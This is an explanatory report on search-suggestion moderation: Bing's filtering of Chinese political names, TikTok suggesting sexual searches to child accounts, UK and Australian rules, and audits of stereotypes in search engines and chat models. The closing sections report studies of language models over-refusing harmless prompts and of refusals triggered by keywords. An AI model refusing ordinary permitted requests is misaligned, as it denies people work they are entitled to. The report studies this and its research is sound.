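More names reach 35 searches in countries where more people use Bing, so the method can detect more missing names there. The totals therefore don't show which country has the most censorship.

Most of the censored names in English letters belonged to pornographic performers and others whom the researchers grouped under "eroticism". In the American English setting, these made up 433 of the 641. Another 160, a quarter of the total, were cases of what Knockel and Ruan call "collateral" censorship. As with "pond scum", these names seem to have been left out only because they contained the wrong letters. Bing omitted Dick Cheney, the former American vice president, and the actor Dick Van Dyke, apparently because of their first name, and the rapper XXXTentacion because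 of the three Xs.

Only 11 of the 641 were Chinese political names, compared with 1 of 120 in the comparison group. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the test had too few political names to be likely to detect a pattern. To check whether Bing is simply bad at suggesting Chinese names, the researchers ran a second test only on names in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters. All eight censored pinyin names were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of 120 uncensored ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in a million. If Bing were simply bad at suggesting such names, the censored ones would have included singers and actors too.

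The missing names included Xi Jinping, China's leader, and Li Wenliang, the doctor who warned colleagues about early COVID-19 cases in Wuhan. They also included "Tank Man", the nickname of the man who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Zhang Gaoli, a retired vice premier, was the most searched of the names in Chinese characters. The tennis player Peng Shuai had accused him of sexual assault in November 2021, and her disappearance from public view had become world news.

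In the American English setting, Bing showed suggestions for "xi", but none about Xi Jinping, and it showed no suggestions for "xi" followed by a space. It did suggest "president xi jing" and "president xi jinping's". Knockel and Ruan think that Bing collected more candidates than it needed, removed those that matched certain patterns of letters, and showed up to eight of the rest. The pattern apparently missed names with a typo or an apostrophe. On this account, as the user typed more of the name, more of the candidates contained it, until the filter removed them all. An N-strike rule could also have emptied the list, and the researchers knew of no test that would settle how the filter worked.

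The same thing happened in other products that use Bing's suggestions, including the search box in the Windows Start menu and the search engine DuckDuckGo. DuckDuckGo told Vice that its policy was "to not actively censor anything" unless the law required it. It could follow that policy and still leave out Xi Jinping's name, because Bing had already removed it from the suggestions.

### Microsoft's answer

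Citizen Lab (2022) sent Microsoft eight questions on 10 May, before publishing the study. It asked whether Chinese agencies had told Microsoft which words to filter, and whether developers in China made filtering decisions for users elsewhere. It also asked why particular names, including Xi Jinping's, had no suggestions in the United States.

Vice asked Microsoft why American users were not getting suggestions for politically sensitive Chinese names. Microsoft did not answer that question, but said it had fixed a technical error and that a small number of users might have experienced "a misconfiguration that prevented surfacing some valid autosuggest terms". It said it had been unable to reproduce the study's other examples. It also said that suggestions depend largely on what other local users search for, and that a missing suggestion is not proof of blocking.

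Microsoft's last point is correct for any single name, which is why Knockel and Ruan checked search volumes and drew a comparison group. But neither that point nor a misconfiguration alone explains why the missing names were so often political. An accidental error in a setting is unlikely to single out Chinese leaders and dissidents unless a list or rule about them already exists. Microsoft's explanation most plausibly means that a filter meant for China was active in places where it should not have been.

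Knockel replied that the omissions had always fluctuated, and not always towards less censorship. He welcomed the fix but knew of no change in Bing's overall tendency to censor such names outside China. On 18 May, the day after Microsoft responded to Citizen Lab, he and Ruan tested all 366 days of the year, written out as "january first" and so on. In the American English setting, all three forms failed only for "june fourth", the date on which soldiers crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. If a random fault had removed one date, the chance of it being 4 June would have been 1 in 366.

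The study doesn't establish how the censorship reached North America. Knockel and Ruan found no direct evidence that Microsoft wanted to please the Chinese government, and they thought the way the missing names changed over time looked more like a side effect of a complicated system. The difference between the two American settings also suggests a side effect. A policy of hiding Chinese politics from readers abroad would presumably apply to people who use Bing in Chinese, but political names made up a much smaller share of the omissions in the Chinese-language setting than in the English one.

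Bing's American suggestions may also partly reflect searches made in China. When the researchers compared suggestions across 41 regional settings, those for the United States were unusually similar to China's. Dissidents' names could then be rarer in the data because Chinese users avoid searching for them. But people in China have no reason to avoid searching for Xi Jinping, so this can't explain why his name was missing. A filter rule that spread from one region to another could explain why both his name and the dissidents' names were left out.

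Knockel and Ruan conclude that a company can't reliably censor one group of users while leaving others uncensored, and that Microsoft should either stop censoring Bing in China or run it there as a separate service. They cite a series of failures, including an earlier one in June 2021, when Bing returned no images for "tank man" in the United States. Microsoft blamed that on "accidental human error". These cases show that the separation often fails, but they don't prove that better engineering could never achieve it.

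### Thirty days without suggestions

In December 2021, the Chinese government had Bing switch off its suggestions in China for 30 days. This let Knockel and Ruan see what people searched for without suggestions.

The researchers first looked at searches about onions, watermelons and durians. The longer suggestions lost the most traffic during the shutdown, probably because few people would type such long queries themselves.

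They then looked at Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Before the shutdown, Bing's suggestions in China for the movement's name included "Falun Gong dangers" and "When was Falun Gong banned by the state?". During the four weeks without suggestions, Bing recorded no searches for any of these phrases. This is not conclusive, because the figures were erratic at other times too, but it suggests that people searched for the phrases mainly because Bing had proposed them. If so, the phrases were poor evidence of what Chinese users wanted to know, even though real users had clicked on them.

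In the United States, Bing's suggestions for Hillary Clinton's name always put a punctuation mark after it, as in "hillary clinton-age". Between October 2021 and April 2022, Bing recorded 13,710 searches for this phrase and 10,212 for "hillary clinton age", which it did not suggest. Most of these users probably wanted to know her age anyway, so the suggestion may have changed only how they worded the search. But a company that later examined its log would find that the hyphenated query was more popular, and might conclude that it was a good prediction.

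### What an empty list can mean

A suggestion can also be missing for reasons unrelated to censorship. Google Cloud's *Autocomplete for search* describes software that online shops can use to suggest queries. The software removes queries that the shop has blocked or a safety filter rejects, but also very rare ones, such as a search for an air mattress by its exact dimensions. If two queries mean nearly the same thing, it shows only the more popular one, so it may suggest "shoes for women" but not "womans shoes". Knockel and Ruan found a similar effect in Bing, where the actor Gordon Ramsey was missing because Bing suggested the famous chef Gordon Ramsay instead.

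The user sees the same gap in each case. Knockel and Ruan needed about 105,000 names, Bing's search figures and a comparison group to show that one kind of name was missing too often, and they still could not say why. Someone who types "xi jinping" and gets an empty list has none of this information. Jhaver interviewed regular search engine users, who were losing confidence in how companies moderate search but still trusted search engines more than social media.

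A company could publish how many names it blocks in each region, and for what kind of reason, without revealing any particular accusation. Nobody could learn from these figures what Bing had removed beside Jan Muster's name, but an entry for Chinese politics under "United States" would have been hard to overlook, including for Microsoft's own staff.

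## TikTok's search suggestions to child accounts and the British rules

Unlike Bing, whose filters left out names that users had good reason to expect, TikTok showed suggestions that its filters should have caught, according to Global Witness, a British campaign group. The group reported in October 2025 that the video app, which the Chinese company ByteDance owns, had suggested sexual searches to new users who gave their age as 13, before they had typed anything in the search bar.

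### What Global Witness tested

The group's researchers found the problem in April 2025 while working on something else and told TikTok, which said it had acted immediately. In late July and early August they repeated the exercise with four accounts, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. They entered false dates of birth, and TikTok asked for no proof. They then switched on "restricted mode", which TikTok says blocks sexually suggestive content, among other things.

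Nicolaci da Costa reported for CNN that Global Witness set up seven accounts, which presumably includes those from the first round. The researchers used factory-reset phones and accounts with no search history. Otherwise, TikTok could have said that its software was responding to the researchers' earlier searches.

The suggestions appeared under the heading "you may like". Several were openly sexual, and at least one contained an explicit term disguised by a different spelling. They led to videos of women exposing themselves and, at the extreme, to hardcore pornography. Uploaders had hidden the most explicit videos inside innocent footage to get past TikTok's moderation.

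Every account reached pornography within "a small number of clicks", according to The Christian Institute's *TikTok blasted for suggesting hardcore porn to 13-year-olds*, which quotes the Global Witness report. One user needed two clicks, one on the search bar and one on a suggestion.

Seven accounts are too few to estimate how many real 13-year-olds saw such suggestions. If the accounts were independent and only half of all new child accounts led to pornography this quickly, the chance that all seven would do so is 1 in 128. If TikTok gives most new British users a similar starting list, however, the seven accounts are closer to one observation repeated seven times. The researchers also chose to follow the sexual suggestions, which a real child might have ignored, but they received them without searching for anything sexual. The BBC adds that other users had posted comments asking what was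 wrong with their search recommendations, though their ages are unknown.

TikTok replied that it has more than 50 features to keep teenagers safe and removes nine out of ten videos that break its rules before anyone watches them. After the second test, it said it had removed content and launched "improvements to our search suggestion feature". The Christian Institute reports that TikTok acted on more than 90 items and withdrew some of the suggestions.

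The nine-in-ten figure is about videos, so it is weak evidence about suggestions. It may even make the suggestions look worse, because they led children to some of the videos that moderators had missed. TikTok had promised action in April, but the problem was still there in July. The company may have removed only the terms that the researchers reported, or its changes may have failed.

Another campaign group, People vs Big Tech, tested restricted mode from 29 to 31 May 2026 with four British accounts it created for supposed 13-year-olds. The group reports in *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026) that TikTok still showed these accounts suggestions and videos promoting self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. Its researchers had typed in hashtags themselves, so the test is weaker evidence of what TikTok suggests to a child who has not searched for anything.

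### Why this differs from defamation

The complaint is that TikTok recommended the searches, which the company would find hard to deny when the list is headed "you may like". The suggestions contained no accusations, so it makes no sense to ask whether they were true. TikTok cannot say, as Google can, that it helps people finish a search they have begun, because these users had not begun one.

An empty search box also changes what the software can predict. With no typed letters to go on, the simplest ranking rule would show everyone the most popular searches overall. In the statements that the BBC quotes, TikTok did not explain how its software chose the terms. A system that tries to guess what someone "may like" will usually estimate how likely that person is to click on a suggestion. That differs from how likely they are to run the search on their own:

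P(user clicks on q | the app suggests q)

P(user searches for q | the app does not suggest q)

In a hypothetical example, an app shows a sexual suggestion to 1,000 children aged 13, and 80 of them click on it. Only 2 would have made that search without the suggestion. A forecast that 8% would click would have been exactly right, but the suggestion led 78 children to run a search they would not otherwise have made. A more accurate system could make this worse, because it would be better at finding the children most likely to click.

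The company cannot separate the 78 from the other 2 using click data alone. It would have to withhold the suggestion from some users and count how many search for the term anyway. A rough comparison of this kind became possible when Bing switched off its suggestions in China for 30 days.

People who are defamed are also more likely to complain than children who are shown sexual suggestions. R.S. had a strong reason to watch what Google showed beside his name. A 13-year-old who sees a sexual suggestion may be curious or embarrassed and tell nobody, and the parents may never see the list. Liability after notice is therefore less useful for protecting children. In this case, the notice came from researchers who had found the problem by accident.

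A false accusation can damage someone's reputation whatever the reader's age, but an adult may not object to a sexual search suggestion. To protect children without restricting adults, a company has to know which users are children.

### What Ofcom asks of search engines

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that describe how to comply. According to the UK government, companies may use other methods that work equally well, but a company that follows every relevant measure in a code counts as having complied.

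Two sets of Ofcom rules for search services cover suggestions. The *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) is a draft that combines the existing codes, the first of which took effect in March 2025, with amendments not yet in force. The *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services* (2025) adds rules for children. The Act's protections for children began on 25 July 2025.

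| | Illegal content | Content harmful to children |
|---|---|---|
| What users can report | Suggestions that they think lead to the most serious kinds of illegal content, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse | Suggestions that they think lead to pornography, content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or other listed material such as bullying and violence |
| What the service must decide | Whether the wording creates a "clear and material risk" that users will encounter illegal content | Whether the wording creates the same risk for the listed content |
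| What it does if so | Stops recommending the suggestion to anyone in the UK | Stops recommending it on any part of the service that children can access |

Both measures apply only to general search engines with more than 7 million monthly users in the UK. Reporting a suggestion has to be easy. Services with several kinds of risk to children should also publish instructions for reporting suggestions, with one section for parents and another for children that uses pictures, video or interactive elements.

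The requirement covers only the parts of a search engine that children can access, but Ofcom counts every part as accessible unless age checks normally keep children out. A search engine that lets anyone search without an age check therefore has to withdraw the suggestion for adults too.

Ofcom's test suits this kind of harm better than defamation law does, because the test depends on the results a suggestion leads to. A service does not have to decide what the words assert or whether anyone intended them. But Ofcom refers to the risk from the suggestion's *wording*, which may look harmless if people use a code word or change the spelling. A moderator who doesn't recognise the term would have to run the search to see the risk.

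Like the German rule, Ofcom's measures apply after a complaint, but they are less demanding. The German court also required operators to prevent similar violations in future, while Ofcom asks them to stop recommending "the reported predictive search suggestion". Read literally, this means a service could block one spelling and leave others in place until someone reports them.

### TikTok's search box and Ofcom's investigation

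These measures apparently don't cover the search box that Global Witness tested. Ofcom defines a general search service as one that lets people search across the internet, whereas TikTok's users mainly search for videos on TikTok. TikTok has to follow the Act's rules for services on which users share content, which include a duty to use "proportionate systems and processes" to prevent children from encountering pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The duty doesn't mention search suggestions, but it is broad enough to cover one that leads a child to a pornographic video. It was already in force when Global Witness repeated its test.

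On 16 July 2026 Ofcom opened an inquiry into whether TikTok was meeting this duty, as it announced in *Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children* (2026). Ofcom can fine TikTok up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. TikTok said it was "confident" that it complied, according to *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026). Ofcom promised an update in October, but no decision appears to be public yet.

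The announcement does not mention search suggestions. Ofcom was concerned about harmful content in general and about age inference, in which TikTok's software estimates users' ages from their behaviour. Ofcom believes such systems may miss many children who claim to be older. But the Global Witness researchers had told TikTok that they were 13, which should have ruled out sexual suggestions, so better age checks would not have helped those accounts.

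Ofcom fined the provider of a suicide forum £950,000 for failing to keep out illegal content encouraging suicide, according to its *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026). Ofcom does not appear to have fined anyone over a search suggestion.

### Australia: prevention before a complaint

Australia's rules for search engines apply to a suggestion even if no user has reported it. Industry groups drafted the rules, and eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, enforces them. eSafety says they took effect on 27 December 2025.

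eSafety's *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025) requires search engines to have measures designed to prevent suggestions that are sexually explicit or violent, or that would lead to searches for self-harm material. These requirements protect adults as well as children.

The Australian code judges sexual suggestions by their wording but self-harm suggestions by the search results they would produce. A disguised sexual term might therefore get past the code if its words are not explicit, although Ofcom's test could cover it once somebody reported it. The Australian code would be stronger if it also judged sexual suggestions by their results.

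Both rules appear under the heading "unintentional exposure". An adult can still type a complete query for pornography and get results, though the search engine may blur the images by default. The code thus distinguishes between searches that people choose to make and searches that the search engine suggests. Experiments by Olteanu and colleagues support this distinction, since people sometimes objected to a suggestion only because of what the user had typed before it.

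However, the code excludes search tools that are meant mainly for finding material on the service itself and that return results only from there. TikTok's search box seems to fall under this exclusion, so the Australian rule on suggestions probably doesn't cover the problem that Global Witness found. Ofcom's rule doesn't cover it either.

### When a filter hides help

Digital Rights Watch's *The 'Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code' Explainer* (2026) predicts that the Australian code as a whole is unlikely to protect children and will have harmful side effects. One risk of filtering suggestions is that it will also remove ways to find help. If an engine blocks every suggestion containing "suicide", it will not offer suicide [helpline] or suicide [support for families]. Someone in distress who doesn't know that such services exist could learn about them from a suggestion.

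Neither country's rules require such a crude filter. "Suicide helpline" does not create a clear risk of encountering harmful content, and it is not a search for self-harm material. A company may still prefer to block the whole subject, because that is cheaper than checking each phrase and lowers the risk of a fine. Ofcom's measure lets users report a harmful suggestion, but not the absence of a helpful one.

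Regulators mainly answer this objection by requiring search engines to show sources of help in the results. Under Ofcom's codes, large search engines should detect searches about suicide and self-harm, including methods, and prominently display a helpline and links to free support. The helpline must be open 24 hours a day, every day. The children's code also covers eating disorders and requires links that are suitable for children.

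The Australian code has similar rules, but it does not specify the helpline's opening hours. For eating disorders, search engines must take reasonable steps to find a suitable organisation willing to work with them, and must display its helpline once they find one.

Crisis information in the results helps people who complete a search, but not those who type a few words, see an empty list of suggestions and give up. A search engine can reach them too by putting help in the list itself, as Yuan and colleagues' app search system does for users who mention depression.

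The codes' rules on crisis information also don't cover sexual abuse. They require no helpline for a child who searches for help after being abused, so if a filter removes abuse [helpline] from the suggestions, the search engine may offer that child nothing in its place. Ofcom does ask large search engines to show a warning when someone appears to be looking for images of child abuse, but that warning is for potential offenders and links to services that help them avoid offending.

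## Audits of stereotypes in search engines and language models

The suggestion "why are women so [controlling]" is not about a specific person, so no individual can easily sue over it. Most of the evidence about stereotypes comes from *audits* rather than lawsuits. In an audit, researchers send a system chosen inputs from outside and record what it returns. Researchers first audited search engines and later gave the same unfinished questions to language models. A search engine can only show or withhold a completion, but a chat model can also return an objection to the question or a harmless answer.

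### Unfinished questions about twelve groups

Paul Baker and Amanda Potts of Lancaster University set the pattern for later audits in *Why do white people have thin lips?* (2013). They combined question words with the names of 12 social groups, typed the resulting phrases into Google, such as "why do black" and "do gay people", and recorded the suggested completions. They collected 2,690 questions and sorted them by the qualities each mentioned.

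Questions about Muslims and Jews dealt with their appearance or behaviour, while those about white people dealt with their sexual attitudes. According to Baker (2013), in *In the press*, the groups with the most negative stereotypes were black people, gay people and men. Such a count measures what people ask about a group, so the inclusion of men does not show how much they suffer from those questions.

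Baker and Potts assumed that the questions appeared because many people had typed them. They also thought, as quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*, that people would click on the popular ones and so keep them popular. French judges had described the same "snowball effect". Baker and Potts thought young or uncritical users might come to believe the stereotype in such a question, but did not argue that everyone would. They wanted users to be able to flag a suggestion as offensive, and Google to hide it after enough complaints. Google added a link for reporting suggestions four years later.

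Also in 2013, UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, built a campaign around completions such as "women should [stay at home]". In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) objects that the campaign treated search as reflecting users' beliefs, which draws attention away from the search engine. Her objection resembles the German ruling of May 2013, which treated suggestions as Google's own content.

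### Which groups the search engines protected

After the 2016 scandal over its suggestions for "are jews", Google removed many suggestions of that kind. In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2023) examined what was left by typing "why are [group] so" into Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. Leidinger dates these searches to 2022 in *How safe are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*.

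Google and DuckDuckGo offered few stereotypes about sexual orientation, religion, politics or ethnicity, and often made no suggestions. They moderated suggestions about gender and age much less. *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*, a set of slides that Leidinger and Rogers presented in November 2023, gives examples. Google completed "why are women so" with "sensitive" and "controlling", and DuckDuckGo described men as "shallow" and "self-absorbed". Yahoo allowed stereotypes in most categories, and completed "why are jews so" with "cheap".

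Leidinger called this a "hierarchy of concern" in an interview in *Choosing Our Words Carefully* (Hendrix and Rand, 2023). The hierarchy doesn't follow how vulnerable the groups are. She recalled that Google's only completion for Americans was "friendly", that it suggested "tall" and "smart" for Germans, and that it offered nothing for Italians or British people. Google's 2018 policy lists both age and nationality, so it doesn't explain why one received more protection than the other.

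Leidinger thought that unequal power between men and women makes it harder to decide what to remove. Search volume may be another reason. People type "why are women so" for many everyday reasons, so blocking all suggestions for that phrase would remove more harmless ones than doing the same for a group that few people search for.

Other audits found similar gaps. Roy and Ayalon (2020), in *Age and Gender Stereotypes Reflected in Google's Autocomplete Function*, warned that Google's suggestions could spread harmful stereotypes about older adults. Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, found that Google did not moderate ageist suggestions or stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. Google also moderated more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages, so users searching in those languages may see stereotypes that Google would have removed in English.

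### The same question in Google and Baidu

In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) entered unfinished questions about why each of 146 groups is "so ..." into Google and Baidu, China's main search engine. They collected the suggestions in November 2023, using English on Google and two Chinese phrasings on Baidu.

| | Google | Baidu |
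|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientations with any suggestions | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Nationalities with any suggestions | 24 of 47 | 47 of 47 |
| Ethnic and similar groups with any suggestions | 9 of 30 | Almost all |
| Suggestions that changed the question or the group | 53% | 41% |

Google left far more lists empty than Baidu did. But Baidu's full lists did not always contain stereotypes, because many of its suggestions, including all of those about sexual orientation, did not match what the researchers had typed. For example, "Why are bisexual people so" led to "Why can't we talk about bisexuality?"

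Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4, a language model, judge whether the remaining suggestions were positive, neutral or negative. More than half of the suggestions were negative in every category the researchers could score, except nationality on Google. The rates were highest for age and gender. Some of this negativity probably comes from the question itself, since people rarely ask why a group has a good trait.

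The list of groups came from American research. Baidu offered no suggestions for "hipsters" and "boomers", probably because few Chinese users know the terms. The researchers could not tell whether Baidu's changed questions came from a filter or from what its users search for, and Baidu publishes no autocomplete policy that might show which.

### Following suggestions below the first list

All these audits looked only at the first list of suggestions that appears. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, looked beyond that list to find out whether Google's suggestions about politicians differ by gender, age, party or office. The paper did not appear on a preprint server until January 2026, but its data are from February 2022.

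The researchers typed the names of 55 German politicians and recorded the suggestions. They then entered each suggestion as a new query, and repeated this for up to eight levels. For example, "annalena baerbock" led to "address", then "address private", then "address private potsdam". They also added each letter from a to z after the name, which raised the maximum number of first-level suggestions from ten to 270.

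The researchers removed branches of suggestions that were not about the politician, such as those about a town that shares the minister Volker Wissing's surname. They dropped the former minister Gerd Müller altogether because most of the suggestions seemed to be about a footballer with the same name. The final set had 7,919 different suggestions, which a program grouped into politics, places and personal matters.

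Haak and Schaer found that female politicians received a larger share of political suggestions than male ones. Earlier studies, which used only the first list of suggestions, had found the opposite. Haak and Schaer think the top of the list may differ from the levels below it. Their study also included multi-word suggestions, which the earlier studies had left out.

The evidence for a gender difference is weak, however. Gender accounted for 7.4% of the variation in political suggestions, with a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers tested several characteristics against several outcomes, so a result this close to the limit could easily be chance. They also tested gender without accounting for other characteristics. Current ministers also drew more political suggestions, so if women in the sample were more often ministers than men were, the difference may come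 from their jobs.

### What an outsider can learn without the query log

A suggestion appears if enough people search for it and no filter removes it, but an auditor sees only the suggestions that remain. Suppose ten insults about one group are popular enough to appear and the engine removes eight of them, while two about another group are popular enough and it removes neither. The auditor finds two insults about each group and may conclude that the engine treats the groups alike. With the query log, the auditor could see that the engine removed insults about only one group.

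An empty list of suggestions is just as ambiguous. Kayser-Bril found few slanderous or false suggestions on Bing, but the engine was so slow that some suggestions may never have reached the browser. Counting every query would have favoured Bing merely because it was slow. When he counted only the queries that brought up a suggestion, Bing did worse than Google.

Outsiders can still establish what a search engine displays, which is usually all a court or a reader needs to know. They can also compare similar inputs. If Google completes "why are men so" but shows nothing for any of seven sexual orientations, while Yahoo completes questions about most groups, the most likely explanation is a filter at Google. The comparison with Yahoo is imperfect because the two engines have different users.

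To go further, researchers need a measure of demand, such as the search figures Knockel and Ruan had for Bing. Audits also provide little evidence of how many people saw a suggestion, because researchers usually search as anonymous users with no history.

Language models are easier to examine than search engines in one respect, because anyone with a copy of the model can repeat a prompt as often as they like and read off the probability of every next word, including words the model would almost never produce. But developers seldom publish all the training text, so it is hard to tell where an association came from.

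### What models absorb from text

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, used autocomplete to find out which stereotypes language models had learned. They entered five versions of a question, including "why are [group] so" and "what makes [group] so", for 382 groups on Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo. Cleaning the results left about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 groups, such as that comedians are depressed.

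Most of the offensive stereotypes came from Yahoo. No engine returned any about sexual minorities, so the collection is incomplete for the groups whose suggestions were filtered most strictly.

The researchers then looked for the same words in five kinds of language model, including BERT and RoBERTa. These models fill in a blank in a sentence instead of predicting the next token, but like base models they had no training as assistants. For each question, the researchers took the 200 words that the model considered most likely and ranked them by this score:

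score = log [ P(word | question with the group named) / P(word | question with the group blanked out) ]

Dividing by a word's probability when the group is left blank lowers the scores of words that fit any group. In an invented example, a model gives "strict" a probability of 8% after "why are parents so" and 1% when the group is blank. The ratio is 8, and the score, its natural logarithm, is about 2.1. If "different" has a probability of 5% in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

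All the models reproduced some of the stereotypes, and most reproduced those about countries most accurately. This is consistent with people who write web pages and people who type searches sharing the same prejudices. It shows that the models had learned the associations, but not that a chat model built on them would repeat those associations to a user.

Further training changed the associations quickly. Choenni and colleagues trained the models on 4,354 articles from each of five American and British news outlets, in a single pass. In RoBERTa, training on the *New Yorker* added "cold" and "deadly" to the words associated with the police, while training on Fox News added "polite" and "loyal". Some changes were visible after about 1,000 articles. The researchers chose striking examples and warn against firm conclusions about the outlets.

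The training text didn't determine everything, though. The smaller and larger versions of a model learned from the same text but linked the groups to quite different emotions, so a developer who selects the text carefully still has to test the finished model.

### From search boxes to chat models

Diplomatic Courier's *Evaluating Identity Bias in GPT-3 and Google Search Autocompletion* was an early comparison of Google's suggestions with those of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to the public in late 2021. The research group DisinfoLab judged 43.83% of GPT-3's completions biased, against 30.15% of Google's. Google had already filtered its suggestions, so the comparison shows how the products behaved rather than which had the more prejudiced source.

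Liu, Bono and Pierri (2024), in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*, compared Baidu's search suggestions with completions from two chat models, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. They used six Chinese phrasings for 240 groups and told the models to act as sentence completion assistants that supply ten completions each. The models described the groups in more varied ways than the search engine did. Baidu's suggestions and Qwen's completions were negative more often than Ernie's. Baidu makes both Ernie and the search engine, so one company's products can differ in how negatively they describe the same groups.

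The largest of these comparisons, Leidinger and Rogers's *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), tested seven chat models that were popular in March 2024 and small enough to run on a single powerful computer. The prompts combined 171 groups with 12 forms, such as "why are [group]" and "where should [group]", for a total of about 2,050. The models could add up to 20 tokens to each prompt.

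The researchers used four measures. They counted refusals by looking for replies that began with phrases such as "I'm sorry", and left these replies out of the other three measures. A second program looked for toxic replies, including ones that express hatred indirectly. Two others scored *sentiment* (how positive the wording is) and *regard* (how favourably the reply presents the group).

They ran the whole test twice, the second time with a short safety instruction before each prompt:

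| Model | Refused, no instruction | Toxic replies, no instruction | Refused, with instruction | Toxic replies, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 71.6% | 1 | 98.7% | 2 |
| Mistral | 62.0% | 6 | 45.2% | 3 |
| Qwen1.5 | 40.4% | 1 | 26.6% | 8 |
| Zephyr | 18.3% | 6 | 15.6% | 7 |
| Sailor | 8.4% | 12 | 9.5% | 60 |
| Starling | 7.0% | 0 | 24.3% | 1 |
| Falcon | 0% | 162 | 0% | 222 |

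Most toxic replies were about ethnic groups, followed by nationalities. This surprised the researchers, because search engines protect ethnic groups carefully. But Falcon produced 162 of the 188 toxic replies in the first test, so the ranking of groups mainly reflects that model's replies.

### Refusing is not the same as avoiding stereotypes

Llama-2 and Starling had almost the same number of toxic replies, but they got there differently. The number depends on how often a model answers and on how often its answers are toxic:

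share of toxic replies = share of prompts answered × share of answers that are toxic

Llama-2 answered only 28% of the prompts. Starling answered 93%, and none of its answers was toxic. It also had the highest sentiment and regard scores in the first test. A ranking based only on refusals would have put Starling near the bottom, just above Falcon.

Refusals remove harmless completions along with bad ones, just as an empty list of suggestions does. Many of the prompts, such as "where do Australians", contain no insult and don't invite one, so refusing to continue them protects nobody.

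The models' refusals also varied with the group named in the prompt. The word "gay" led several of them to refuse, while "bisexual" and "asexual" rarely did. Llama-2 refused most often when the prompt mentioned white people, and less often when it mentioned Black women. These patterns suggest that some refusals depend on particular words in the prompt rather than on how harmful an answer would be.

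Some refusals came after the model had already completed the question. Falcon, for example, completed a question about Black women with "so angry" and then apologised that it could not respond. The simple count included only refusals at the start of a reply, so it recorded none for Falcon. A second method, which assessed the whole reply, gave a refusal rate of 29%.

Starling's score of zero means only that a program found no toxic replies among the answers. Starling may still have generalised about groups. "Asians are good at maths" is a stereotype, but it contains no hostility, so the program might well not flag it.

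A chat model can also go further than autocomplete by completing a question and then answering it. In early results Leidinger and Rogers presented in November 2023, Llama 2 completed questions with stereotypes and then offered explanations and evidence for them. The search suggestion "why are stepmothers so [mean]" may be only a guess at what the user wants to ask, but an answer that explains why stepmothers are mean presupposes that they are, which is much closer to endorsing the stereotype.

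Those slides describe Llama 2 as having no moderation, although the chat version refused most prompts in the 2024 study. Results reported under one model name can evidently vary greatly with the version and set-up.

### Why a safety instruction can make things worse

The developers of Mistral wrote the safety instruction to steer their own model away from harmful content. Leidinger and Rogers write that stereotyping declined with the instruction in every model except Sailor and Falcon. Their regard scores match this, but the number of toxic replies rose in six of the seven models. Most of these increases are too small to be meaningful because the researchers drew only one reply per prompt, but the increases for Sailor and Falcon are too large to dismiss for that reason.

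The study did not test the cause. One plausible explanation is that models have to learn to obey such instructions. For a next-token predictor, the instruction is just more text before the question. Training can teach the model that a polite and careful reply follows this kind of text. Without that training, a passage about harmful content may only make harmful content more likely to come next.

Falcon fits this explanation, since its developers had not trained it on a chat format that separates instructions from a user's words. Mistral, the only model that gave fewer toxic replies, also fits, but a drop from six to three is weak evidence. The explanation doesn't account for Sailor, which did have a chat format.

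The instruction also made Mistral and Qwen refuse less often and describe the groups more favourably, possibly because it led them to give kind answers instead of refusing. Most of the models gave toxic replies much more often when used as plain text completers rather than as chat assistants.

### What has changed in newer models

These results are out of date because developers have since replaced all seven models. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 mostly newer models, using over seven million replies. All 21 are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Two of them also sorted the replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers.

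The researchers measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe replies to harmful ones. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two was −0.03, or practically zero. A model's readiness to refuse harmless prompts therefore reveals almost nothing about how it handles harmful ones. Five of the models illustrate the range on one set of prompts:

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts |
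|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can be safe without many needless refusals. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both. Falcon's successor gave no unsafe replies. The tests differ too much to compare this result directly with the 2024 Falcon's, but Falcon's developers had clearly changed something.

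To compare groups fairly, Al Hasan and Biswas had to correct for differences between the prompts about each group. Suppose that 80% of the prompts about one group are hostile, but only 20% of those about another. A model that refuses 90% of hostile prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention, will refuse 74% of the prompts about the first group and 26% of those about the second, although it treats both groups identically. The difference disappears if the prompts about each group contain the same mix of hostile and harmless ones. In the examples they give from the real data, the correction was at most about two percentage points. Auditors of search engines can't make a similar correction, because they don't know how many of the searches about each group are hostile.

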